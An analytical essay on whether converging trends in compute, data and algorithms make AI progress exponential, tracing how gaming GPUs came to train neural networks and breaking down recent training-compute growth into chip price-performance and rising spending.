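# Do hardware and data trends explain the pace of AI progress? Gaming chips, converging inputs and the case for exponential growth

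## The argument that converging trends make AI progress exponential

The convergence argument is a popular explanation of why artificial intelligence has improved so quickly since about 2012. According to this argument, three inputs drive progress: computing power (compute), data and software. Proponents say these inputs first came together in the early 2010s and have each grown exponentially since, and that their combined growth makes the abilities of AI systems grow exponentially too. Journalists, chip makers and AI executives have all made versions of this case. If progress does follow from a few steady trends, forecasters can predict it mostly by extrapolating them.

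Most modern AI systems are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Networks learn this behaviour through training instead of following rules written by hand. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains that training begins with random weights. The training program runs the network on an example, strengthens the connections that push towards the right answer, weakens those that push away from it, and moves on to the next example, sometimes trillions of times. The inputs to this process are data (the examples), software (the network's design and the rule for adjusting it) and compute (the arithmetic). Researchers count compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single calculation on two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number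 of FLOP used to train it.

### Kelly, Nvidia and Suleyman

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, published an early version of this argument there on 27 October 2014, according to History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs that Finally Unleased AI on the World*. Kelly (2016), in *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs*, repeated it for a book. His three breakthroughs are cheap parallel computation, big data and better algorithms. The cheap computation came from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once and were first sold for video games. The data came from the internet, such as search results, web cookies and Wikipedia. The algorithms were methods for training networks with many layers. Kelly called the combination a "perfect storm" and concluded, without giving a growth rate, that "AI will keep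 improving" as long as the trends continued.

NVIDIA, the dominant maker of GPUs, sums up the same account in a slogan: "Three converging forces brought about the era of AI". The forces are stores of data, deep learning algorithms and GPU computing. In *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, its chief executive, Huang, also gives a rate: "Progress is exponential. Adoption is exponential." The figures he gives alongside this claim are a 50-fold speed-up in training over three years and a 35-fold rise, over two years, in the number of companies working with NVIDIA on deep learning. Neither measures what AI can do. For ability, he lists milestones, such as programs beating the best human score on an image-recognition test by 2015.

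The fullest recent statement of the argument comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now works at Microsoft. Suleyman (2026), in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, starts from the trillionfold rise in the training compute of the largest models, from 10^14 FLOP in 2010 to more than 10^26 in 2025. He calls the GPU's fitness for neural networks one of history's "happiest accidents". He also points to faster chips, faster memory, networks that let hundreds of thousands of chips work as one machine, record investment, and algorithms that halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. He argues that better AI follows from all this compute, which he expects to increase another thousandfold by the end of 2028.

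Data is nearly absent from this version. Suleyman mentions a data shortage only as an objection sceptics raise. The three trends in the argument therefore vary more than the slogan suggests, so it is worth checking which ones each author is combining.

### The five premises

Taken apart, the argument needs five claims:

1. Around 2012, gaming chips, internet-scale data and better algorithms met and caused a jump in what AI could do.
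2. Each of the inputs grows exponentially.
3. The inputs are separate from one another, and their effects multiply.
4. Exponential growth in the inputs becomes exponential growth in capability.
5. The trend will continue.

The claim that each input grows exponentially has the strongest support. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, give yearly growth of about 5 times for the training compute of the most compute-intensive models, 2.5 times for the size of training datasets, and 2 to 6 times for the efficiency of algorithms. They judge such growth technically feasible until around 2030, but report that experts disagree about whether it will happen. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, went further, writing that these inputs drive progress "predictably". But the expert he relied on, Jaime Sevilla of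 the research group Epoch, predicted that developers would raise spending until extra compute was no longer worth its cost, and that compute would then grow more slowly, at the pace at which chips get cheaper.

A person can accept some of the five claims and reject others, as Kelly did. Three years after his article, Kelly (2017) argued against the idea that AI was improving exponentially. He defined exponential growth as a doubling "in power on some regular interval", looked for evidence of it in AI, and found none. He wrote that only the inputs were growing exponentially. When he asked Ray Kurzweil, the inventor best known for exponential forecasts, Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability requires an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady pace.

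Kurzweil replies that if ability rises with the logarithm of the inputs, multiplying the inputs by ten always adds the same amount of ability, so inputs that grow tenfold every year produce linear progress. Suleyman looks at much the same inputs and writes that AI "is not linear. It is exponential." They agree about the compute but disagree about how it translates into capability. That is the hardest of the five premises to support, partly because it requires a unit of ability in which "twice as capable" means something. Kelly's "nowhere" was based on the evidence of 2017, and much better measurements exist now.

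### Linear, exponential, accelerating and S-shaped growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period (10, 20, 30, 40), while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor (10, 20, 40, 80). A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, which is called its doubling time.

Exponential growth can be slow. Money at 2% interest grows exponentially but takes 35 years to double. In everyday speech, though, "exponential" just means "very fast", and Suleyman uses it this way when he calls the growth in the memory bandwidth of leading AI chips (how quickly a chip can fetch its data) "not quite exponential". He gives the bandwidth as 2 terabytes per second in 2020 and 8 in 2024. That fourfold rise in four years is equivalent to doubling every two years, which is the pace of Moore's law, the standard example of exponential growth in computing.

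Growth accelerates, as the term is used here, when the growth *rate* rises and the doubling time therefore shortens, as in the series 10, 20, 60, 240. On an S-curve, the growth rate falls instead. The curve looks exponential at first, passes an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 90% of its original rate, a difference that noisy data will easily hide. At half the ceiling, the inflection point, the rate has halved. A run of exponential growth, however long, therefore cannot by itself rule out an S-curve.

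Bengio and colleagues worked with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to develop four scenarios for AI up to 2030, and they give a historical example for each. All four examples looked like rapid progress for a while, but two later slowed. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at around 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery flourished from the 1940s to the 1960s, then slowed once researchers had made the easy discoveries. Moore's law held for five decades. DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020, as new methods replaced old ones.

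Charts of AI progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step up multiplies the quantity by ten. According to Henshall, training the Perceptron, a 1957 network that learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, took about 700,000 operations, while training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 21 septillion (2.1 × 10^25). On an ordinary chart that included GPT-4, nearly all earlier systems would lie flat along the bottom. On a logarithmic chart, exponential growth is a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the doubling time shrinks, the line bends upwards. S-curves and linear growth both bend towards the horizontal.

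Some authors quote doubling times and others quote yearly factors. The conversion is

yearly factor = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

and small differences in doubling time matter more than they seem to:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 32 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | about 380 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | about 100,000 times |

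Suleyman's trillionfold rise over 15 years means growth of 6.3 times a year, or a doubling every 4.5 months. Bengio and colleagues report fivefold yearly growth, which is a doubling every 5.2 months.

### Three meanings of "convergence"

The word "convergence" covers three different claims, and the argument tends to slide from one to another. They explain different things.

One claim is that AI needed all the inputs at once. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who built the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, told an interviewer that "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time" with AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Understanding AI argues that researchers in the 1990s had networks of much the same design, but no chip fast enough to train a large one and too few pictures to train it on. If that is right, it explains when the jump came,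 but not why steady growth would follow. Taken strictly, the claim even counts against rapid growth, because when a process needs several ingredients in fixed proportion, the scarcest one limits the pace, however plentiful the others are.

Another claim is that the inputs multiply, and this one does yield a growth rate. Suppose training compute doubles every *a* months, while better software doubles what each FLOP achieves every *b* months. After *t* months the combined growth is

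2^(t/a) × 2^(t/b) = 2^(t × (1/a + 1/b))

The product is another exponential. Its doubling time, ab/(a + b), is shorter than either *a* or *b* and is constant because it does not depend on *t*. Researchers call this product effective compute. With compute doubling every 5.2 months and software every 8 months, effective compute doubles about every 3.1 months and grows 14-fold in a year. However many exponentials "collide", their product is still a straight line on the logarithmic chart, only steeper.

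*The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong written after the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, multiplies these trends for the decade to 2030. It estimates gains of 100 to 1,000 times from algorithms, 1,000 to 10,000 times from bigger budgets and 8 to 13 times from hardware, for a total of 800,000 to 130 million times more "equivalent compute". Two of the three trends, budgets and hardware, are ways of getting more compute, and the estimate again leaves out data. Multiplying the trends also multiplies their uncertainties, so the top of the range is about 160 times the bottom, even though the two ends correspond to similar-sounding doubling times of 4.5 and 6.1 months. The author later added a note expressing less confidence in the algorithmic estimate, after a commenter objected that the efficiency figures came from tasks researchers had already solved, where shortcuts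 are easy to find, while accuracy on ImageNet itself had improved only logarithmically.

In practice, gains from different inputs also don't multiply perfectly. Suleyman reports that eight of Nvidia's 2023-era chips trained a standard language model in 5.5 minutes, 30 times faster than the 167 minutes that eight of its older chips took. Using 256 of the newer chips, 32 times as many, made training only about 16.5 times faster again, because the chips spent much of their time passing data to one another. The combined speed-up was about 500 times, rather than the 960 times that multiplying 30 by 32 would give.

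Suleyman forecasts a thousandfold increase in "effective compute" between April 2026 and the end of 2028, or nearly 13-fold growth a year. If the term has its usual meaning, which includes software progress, this is slightly below the 14-fold rate above, and he is simply extending the trends. Earlier in his essay, however, he defines it as the number of calculations a computer actually completes during training. On that definition, the forecast requires a yearly growth factor twice that of the previous 15 years, and he would need to justify that acceleration.

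The remaining claim, that the inputs speed each other up, could supply the reason. Suleyman says that the trends "combine and reinforce each other", though most of his figures show them combining rather than reinforcing each other. Huang, in *The Intelligent Industrial Revolution*, proposed a loop in which billions of devices send back data on what they learn and make every other device smarter. Researchers now most often discuss a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Bengio and colleagues note that developers routinely use AI tools to write training code, design hardware and generate synthetic training data, which affects all three inputs. They also found very little evidence on how strong the feedback is. In a pilot study they cite, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that, in the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to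 2024. Generalist forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

Feedback can change the shape of the growth curve, while multiplying exponential trends together cannot. If a quantity grows in proportion to its size, the growth is exponential. If its percentage growth rate is also proportional to its size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. Nothing physical can follow such a curve to the end, but weaker feedback of the same kind would still keep shortening the doubling time.

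A single drop in the doubling time is weaker evidence of a feedback loop, because a new trend joining the old ones has the same effect. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* cites an OpenAI analysis in which the compute of the largest training runs doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterward. Budgets had been roughly flat until then, and developers began to spend more, which is enough to explain the change without a feedback loop.

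## How graphics chips made for games came to train neural networks

The compute used in the largest training runs began to grow much faster around 2012, about when researchers moved neural networks onto graphics cards. Supporters of the convergence argument say this move set off the boom, and the basic facts support them. The cards were consumer products designed for games, and a network trained on two of them won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. It is much less clear how long the boom would have been delayed without them.

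### Why the same chip suits pixels and neurons

Most software runs on a computer's central processing unit (CPU), which engineers design to finish a single task quickly. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010), a paper by researchers at the CPU maker Intel, explains that much of a CPU consists of circuitry for guessing which instruction comes next and for reordering work to avoid delays. That leaves room for only a few cores, the units that do the calculating. The researchers tested an Intel chip with four cores.

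GPU designers can leave most of that circuitry out, because a chip can work out the colour of each pixel on a screen without knowing the others. A short delay to one pixel also doesn't matter as long as the whole frame is ready on time, so when the data for one pixel is slow to arrive from memory, the GPU switches to another. The GTX 280, an Nvidia gaming card from 2008, had 240 small cores.

Neural networks also break up into many small, independent sums. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. Take two neurons with three weights each, and two tiny images of three pixels each:

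| | Image A: pixels 2, 1, 1 | Image B: pixels 0, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1: weights 1, 2, 0 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Neuron 2: weights −1, 1, 3 | −2 + 1 + 3 = 2 | 0 + 3 + 6 = 9 |

Each of the four totals takes three multiplications and two additions. No total depends on another, so four cores could compute them at once. The whole operation is a matrix multiplication, with the weights as one grid of numbers and the images as the other.

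Real networks have much bigger grids. With 1,000 neurons, 1,000 pixels and 1,000 images, there are a million independent totals and a billion multiplications. The two grids hold only two million numbers between them, so the chip uses each number 1,000 times. This reuse helps because fetching a number from memory often takes longer than multiplying it.

Training also relies on matrix multiplications. They make up most of the calculations in backpropagation, an algorithm that starts from the errors in the network's final layer and works backwards to find how each weight should change.

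### From drawing rectangles to CUDA

At first, programmers could use a GPU only through drawing commands, so Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, expressed a network's calculations as a drawing task. They stored the weights and the inputs as two textures, the images that games wrap around objects, and had the card draw a rectangle across the whole screen. For each pixel, the card multiplied a row of weights by a column of inputs and recorded the total as the pixel's colour. Given the table above, it would have drawn four pixels with the colour values 4, 6, 2 and 9.

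Oh and Jung's network, which looked for text in images, ran about 20 times faster on a GPU than on a CPU, even though preparing the textures took 88% of the GPU's time. But the network had already been trained. A year later, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a small network to read handwritten digits in the same roundabout way. Their best usable result was only 3.3 times faster than ordinary CPU code. One card was 7 times faster, but it rounded numbers so coarsely that the trained network made about twice as many errors.

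*High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla et al., 2006) reports similar gains for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and later became the standard design for image recognition. The GPU made them 3.1 to 4.1 times faster, but rewriting the CPU code alone made them 2.4 to 3.0 times faster.

Steinkraus and colleagues thought a threefold gain was worth the trouble because they had seen what happened to chips built specially for machine learning. Those chips were expensive, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and gamers' spending funded a faster generation every so often. Researchers could run their old code on the new card, and the latest upgrade had doubled its speed.

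Programmers no longer had to disguise their calculations as graphics once they had CUDA, a platform Nvidia announced in 2006 that let them write for the GPU in a language much like C, a standard programming language. Huang expected scientists to use it for jobs such as weather simulation and oil exploration, but investors were unimpressed. According to a *New Yorker* account that Understanding AI quotes, Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008 (a terrible year for shares generally), and CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. Suleyman's phrase "happiest accidents" is only half right, because although nobody at Nvidia planned for neural networks, the company deliberately spent a fortune making its gaming chips useful for more than games.

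Much larger speed-ups followed. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, kept all of a network's weights in the card's own memory and sent over the training examples in large batches, which avoided most of the slow transfers. A network with 45 million weights could then learn from a million examples in 29 minutes, compared with more than a day on their CPU. They also cut the training time of a 100-million-weight network from several weeks to about a day. Comparable published networks at the time had 2 to 4 million weights.

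In the same year, Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, reported training convolutional networks about 100 times faster with graphics chips. Krizhevsky (2009), then a student at the University of Toronto, found in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* that his GPU did the main calculation 125 to 150 times faster than a CPU. He could train a network on 60,000 small images in about 20 minutes. The network classified 58% of new images correctly, compared with 65% for the best of his other methods.

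In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) set an accuracy record, getting only 35 of 10,000 handwritten digits wrong. They used the plainest kind of neural network and trained it with backpropagation, which they called "the ancient algorithm". The network was large, and they trained it for a long time on slightly distorted copies of the training images, so that it rarely received the same image twice. The best run took 114.5 hours on a GPU and would have taken about six months on their CPU, which was 40 times slower. They suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than "advances in algorithms and software".

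| Work | What the GPU sped up | Reported speed-up over a CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and Jung, 2004 | Running a trained network | 20 times |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | Training a small network | 3.3 times |
| *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, 2006 | Convolutional networks | 3.1 to 4.1 times |
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | Training networks of various sizes | 12 to 72 times |
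| Krizhevsky, 2009 | The convolution step of training | 125 to 150 times |
| Scherer and Behnke, 2009 | Training convolutional networks | About 100 times |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | Training a plain deep network | 40 times |

The training speed-ups became much larger after CUDA's release, but the cards had also become much faster by then, so CUDA can't account for the whole increase.

Krizhevsky next built AlexNet with Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, and trained it on 1.2 million images using two GTX 580s, gaming cards that had cost $500 each when new. Training took five to six days. The network had about 60 million weights, and the cards' memory was the main limit on its size. In the contest, a program made five guesses about each picture and scored an error if all five were wrong. The Toronto team's error rate was 15.3%, while the runner-up's was 26.2%. Peddie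 (2026), in *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*, dates the GPU's position as the standard chip for AI training from this result.

### AlexNet without the gaming cards

AlexNet took 5.5 days to train on two graphics cards. Multiplying that time by two, and then by the speed-up of one card over a CPU, gives a rough estimate of how long one CPU would have taken.

| Assumed speed-up of one card | Whose figure | AlexNet's training time on one CPU |
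|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Lee and colleagues | 4 weeks |
| 40 times | Cireşan and colleagues | 14 months |
| 72 times | Raina and colleagues | 2.2 years |
| 150 times | Krizhevsky | 4.5 years |

The estimate is crude because it assumes that two cards do twice the work of one and ignores that both GPUs and CPUs had improved by 2012. But these problems are small compared with the gap between four weeks and four and a half years, which seems to come mostly from how well people had programmed the CPU.

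Lee and colleagues tested claims that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times faster than CPUs. After they tuned the code for both kinds of chip, the GPU was on average only 2.5 times faster across 14 tasks, including matrix multiplication and convolution. Intel had an obvious interest in this result, and a blogger, mrb, fairly objected that the company had compared a recent CPU with a GPU that was two years old and two generations behind. The GTX 580 that AlexNet used could theoretically do about 2.5 times as many operations per second as the GTX 280 that Intel tested. Adjusting for the faster GPU but keeping the same CPU raises the estimate from 4 weeks to about 10.

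The older papers also suggest that CPU code had room for improvement. When Steinkraus and colleagues switched to Intel's own mathematics library, their CPU trained its network 2.2 times faster, leaving the GPU only 1.5 times faster than the CPU. The 72-fold gap that Raina and colleagues measured on their largest networks is harder to attribute to poor code, because they used a highly tuned library. However, the specifications of the two chips imply that their card could do only about 12 times as many multiplications and additions per second as their two CPU cores. The measured gap was six times that size, which suggests that the CPU spent much of its time waiting.

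So a patient team with one well-programmed CPU could probably have trained AlexNet in one to three months. The cards still mattered, because researchers choose much of a convolutional network's design by trial and error. A team that waits ten weeks for each result gets five tries a year, while a team with two GTX 580s gets more than 60. Few researchers knew how to program a CPU for maximum speed, and the lower rows of the table apply to those who didn't.

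The alternative to GPUs was to use many CPUs. In 2012 Google researchers trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million images from YouTube videos. The network learned to respond to cats and human faces without labels. Training took three days on 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, reproduced the result on three machines with four gaming GPUs each, or 12 in total. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) lists their equipment as two CPU cores and four GPUs, which undercounts the GPUs.

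At face value, each card replaced more than 1,300 CPU cores, far more than any paper in the table of speed-ups reports. The figure is probably so high because spreading one network over 1,000 machines wastes a lot of time on communication. Coates and colleagues calculated that a GPU could work out an update for a medium-sized network in milliseconds per image, but would need at least eight seconds to send it to another machine over an ordinary office network. Gaming cards alone would not have been enough, so they also used InfiniBand, a much faster kind of connection from high-performance computing.

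The Google experiment also shows that the computing power for something like AlexNet existed in 2012 without gaming chips, though it belonged to Google. Without the chips, deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) would probably still have taken off, but later, and in the data centres of a few large companies instead of a university lab in Toronto. How long a small lab would have had to wait for fast enough CPUs depends on the same disputed speed-up. If CPU performance doubles every two years, it takes under three years to make up a factor of 2.5, and more than ten to make up a factor of 40.

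### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks, which lost this lottery before they won it. By her account, researchers had invented backpropagation by 1963 and reinvented it twice, and had combined it with deep convolutional networks by 1989, but the field took about two more decades to accept that deep networks worked. She blames much of the delay on CPUs, which were bad at large matrix multiplications because all the data had to pass through a single channel between processor and memory.

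People tried to build better chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s. Hooker lists several, including an analogue chip from 1991, and says they were short-lived because every new version needed custom silicon and there was no consumer market to pay for it. She writes that a next-generation chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Engineers already knew that neural networks needed parallel hardware, so gaming's main contribution may have been the millions of customers they lacked.

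The lottery also put other methods at a disadvantage. When Steinkraus and colleagues looked for algorithms to run on a GPU, they rejected several popular ones that fetched data from memory too often. One was the support vector machine, which finds the best boundary between categories of examples. Support vector machines won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, but they benefited much less from GPUs than neural networks, which ran up to 100 times faster on them.

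One good reply to Hooker is that researchers in the 1990s lacked images as well as fast chips. In 1998 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, described a network with seven layers and 60,000 weights, according to Understanding AI. AlexNet had eight layers and 1,000 times as many weights, so it also needed far more images.

Krizhevsky's own results support this reply. In 2009 he already had a GPU and a speed-up of more than 100, and his network still performed worse than his other methods. By 2012 he had 20 times as many images, and larger ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the later network was also much deeper and used some newer techniques. These included a simpler function inside each neuron, which made training easier, and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training so that the network can't just memorise its examples. But all of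 these differences are in data or software.

Coates and colleagues ran into the same limit, but with far more computing power than they knew how to use. After reproducing Google's result, they used 16 machines to train a network six times larger, with 11 billion weights. It did slightly worse. Its best neuron for spotting cats was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 73.0% in the smaller network, on a test where guessing scored 64.7%.

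Moore's law alone was probably not enough to make neural networks practical. Jeff Dean, who leads much of Google's AI work, wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training networks with 64 processors at once. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, recalls that he expected this to be enough, when the field needed about a million times more computing power. He credits Moore's law with delivering it by about 2008. But Hooker estimates that microprocessors improved about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010. If both figures are roughly right, a single CPU was still at least a thousand times too slow, and only many processors working in parallel could close the gap, whether they were GPUs or a data centre full of CPUs.

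Hooker concedes that her central claim is hard to test, since nobody can rerun history with different chips. Her clearest modern example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to better recognise rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips. This shows that hardware makes some ideas harder to try, but capsule networks might not have outperformed rival designs even on chips that suited them.

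### From gaming cards to AI chips

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can shape hardware as well as adapt to it, contrary to what the lottery metaphor suggests. By writing algorithms for upcoming chips, they can create a market for those chips. After AlexNet, neural networks created such a market, and chip designers began to build for them.

They had two properties of neural networks to exploit. Dean explains that nearly all the work is matrix arithmetic, so a designer can drop whatever else a chip normally has to do. Networks also tolerate rough numbers. Scientific software usually stores each number in 32 or 64 bits, but 16 bits are generally enough for training a network, and 8 or even 4 for using one. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. (The card that spoiled Steinkraus's training in 2005 used 24 bits. Programmers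 have since learned to stop small changes to the weights from being rounded away.)

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, used both properties. It multiplied matrices of 8-bit numbers and ran only networks that had already been trained. Dean reports that it was 10 to 100 times better than the CPUs and GPUs of its day in speed and performance per watt. Google later built TPUs for training as well and connected them into large supercomputers.

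Nvidia also began to tailor its GPUs to low-precision arithmetic and added tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices. Peddie dates the "Tensor Core era" from 2018 and says that AI has been the dominant use of GPUs since then. According to Understanding AI, Nvidia's market value rose from less than $10 billion in 2012 to more than $3 trillion in 2024, mainly because of demand for chips such as the H100, which Nvidia optimised for training neural networks. Peddie, whose firm tracks the market, now counts 151 companies offering 292 AI processors.

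The modern AI chip is therefore descended from the gaming card, but AI developers now buy it and their networks determine its design. This has a drawback that Hooker predicted. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, could lock the field into that design and hold back alternatives such as text diffusion. Hardware built for other purposes held back neural networks in a similar way in the early 2000s.

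### A step, not a slope

Gaming chips help explain why deep learning took off around 2012 and why it started in a university, but they explain much less about the pace since then. Moving from CPUs to GPUs multiplies the available computing power once. On a logarithmic chart, that looks like a single step up, and other factors determine the slope of the line after it.

Suleyman's trillionfold rise in training compute amounts to 12 factors of ten. The switch to graphics chips accounts for just over two of them, even using Krizhevsky's 150-fold speed-up, the largest in the table. If chips designed for AI then brought another 100-fold gain, the top of Dean's range for the first TPU, that would account for two more and still leave nearly eight.

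Gaming accounted for some of the early growth in training compute. Gamers kept buying new cards, so Nvidia kept making faster ones, and researchers got the improvement almost for free. Steinkraus and colleagues were already counting on this in 2005. But a faster card every couple of years at the same price could not have made training compute grow five or six times a year. Developers also had to use, and pay for, many more chips.

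## Growth in computing power: better chips against more money

Training compute can grow because chips get better or because developers use more of them or run them for longer. The usual yardstick for chips is Moore's law, which *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes as a doubling of transistor density about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that chips compute with. People often use the law more loosely to mean that computing speed doubles every two years. Neither version includes price. A developer on a fixed budget gains little from a chip that is twice as fast and twice as expensive, so a more useful measure is price-performance, or computing speed per dollar.

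### How researchers estimate training compute

Some developers publish a model's training compute. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the research institute's database of AI models, sets out two main methods. If researchers know the hardware, they multiply:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. In large training runs it is typically 30% to 50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

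The other method is to count operations. When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Backpropagation costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to 6 FLOP per weight:

training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens × passes through the data

Convolutional networks need a longer sum, because they use each weight at many places in an image.

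OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* uses both methods to estimate the computation used to train AlexNet. Training ran for about 5.5 days on two gaming cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 33%, that comes to 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting operations gives about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP, based on 90 passes through 1.2 million images, with 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image and 6 FLOP per step.

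Few estimates are this good. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. It labels such estimates "speculative", meaning that the true figure could be 31 times higher or lower. The estimate for GPT-4 is 21 septillion operations, so the range runs from about 0.7 to 650 septillion. Trend lines can still be reliable despite such errors because they draw on many models, but only if the errors aren't all in the same direction.

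### Growth rates in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives these rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |

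Frontier models are those close to the record for training compute when they come out. The training compute of the top five has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

The last year or so of that trend is the least certain. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Either developers have trained much larger models without revealing enough to estimate the computing power used, or growth has slowed.

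To measure price-performance, Epoch AI divides the total peak speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by their inflation-adjusted cost. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200, and performance per dollar rose only 6% a year. Nvidia then released its Blackwell generation. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips made up nearly 80% of spending, and performance per dollar was roughly doubling every year. The 49% is an average across these two periods, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

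It does match the longer record, though. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, so a dollar now buys about 37 times as much performance. Over the nine years between the two chips, that is also a gain of 49% a year. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, gave a lower figure shortly before Blackwell chips began to sell in large numbers.

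The amount of computing power added each quarter is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. That year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s. Since then, it has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a gap between generations of chips, because Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

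Training compute can grow 5 times a year while new capacity grows 2.5 times, partly because the biggest sites are growing faster than the total. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that training runs are also getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 times a year, close to the measured rate. The largest runs can't outgrow the total forever, but they have had room to do so, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

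### The split between chips and money

A training budget multiplied by the computing speed each dollar buys gives the computing speed a developer can afford. The growth rates multiply in the same way:

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

This is very close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI finds in training compute itself. To divide the credit, it helps to count doublings, because these add up while yearly factors multiply. Fivefold growth is 2.3 doublings a year, and better price-performance supplies just under 0.6 of a doubling, or about a quarter:

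ln 1.49 / ln 5 ≈ 0.25

Spending accounts for most of the rest. The chips' share would be between 19% and 31% based on the confidence interval for price-performance, or 16% based on Rahman's figure of 30% a year.

Better chips account for a quarter of the doublings in training compute, but alone they would have produced far less than a quarter of the compute. If budgets and training times had stayed at their 2020 level while chips improved by 49% a year, training compute would have grown about 11-fold in six years instead of about 10,000-fold.

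The calculation mixes rates from different periods, but chip sales allow a check that doesn't. Adding up Epoch AI's figures for individual chips gives these totals, in 2025 dollars:

| Quarter | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar (an H100 in 2025 = 1) | Computing power sold (early 2023 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0.92 | 1 |
| April to June 2024 | $26.9 billion | 0.98 | 7.6 |
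| October to December 2025 | $60.1 billion | 2.32 | 40 |

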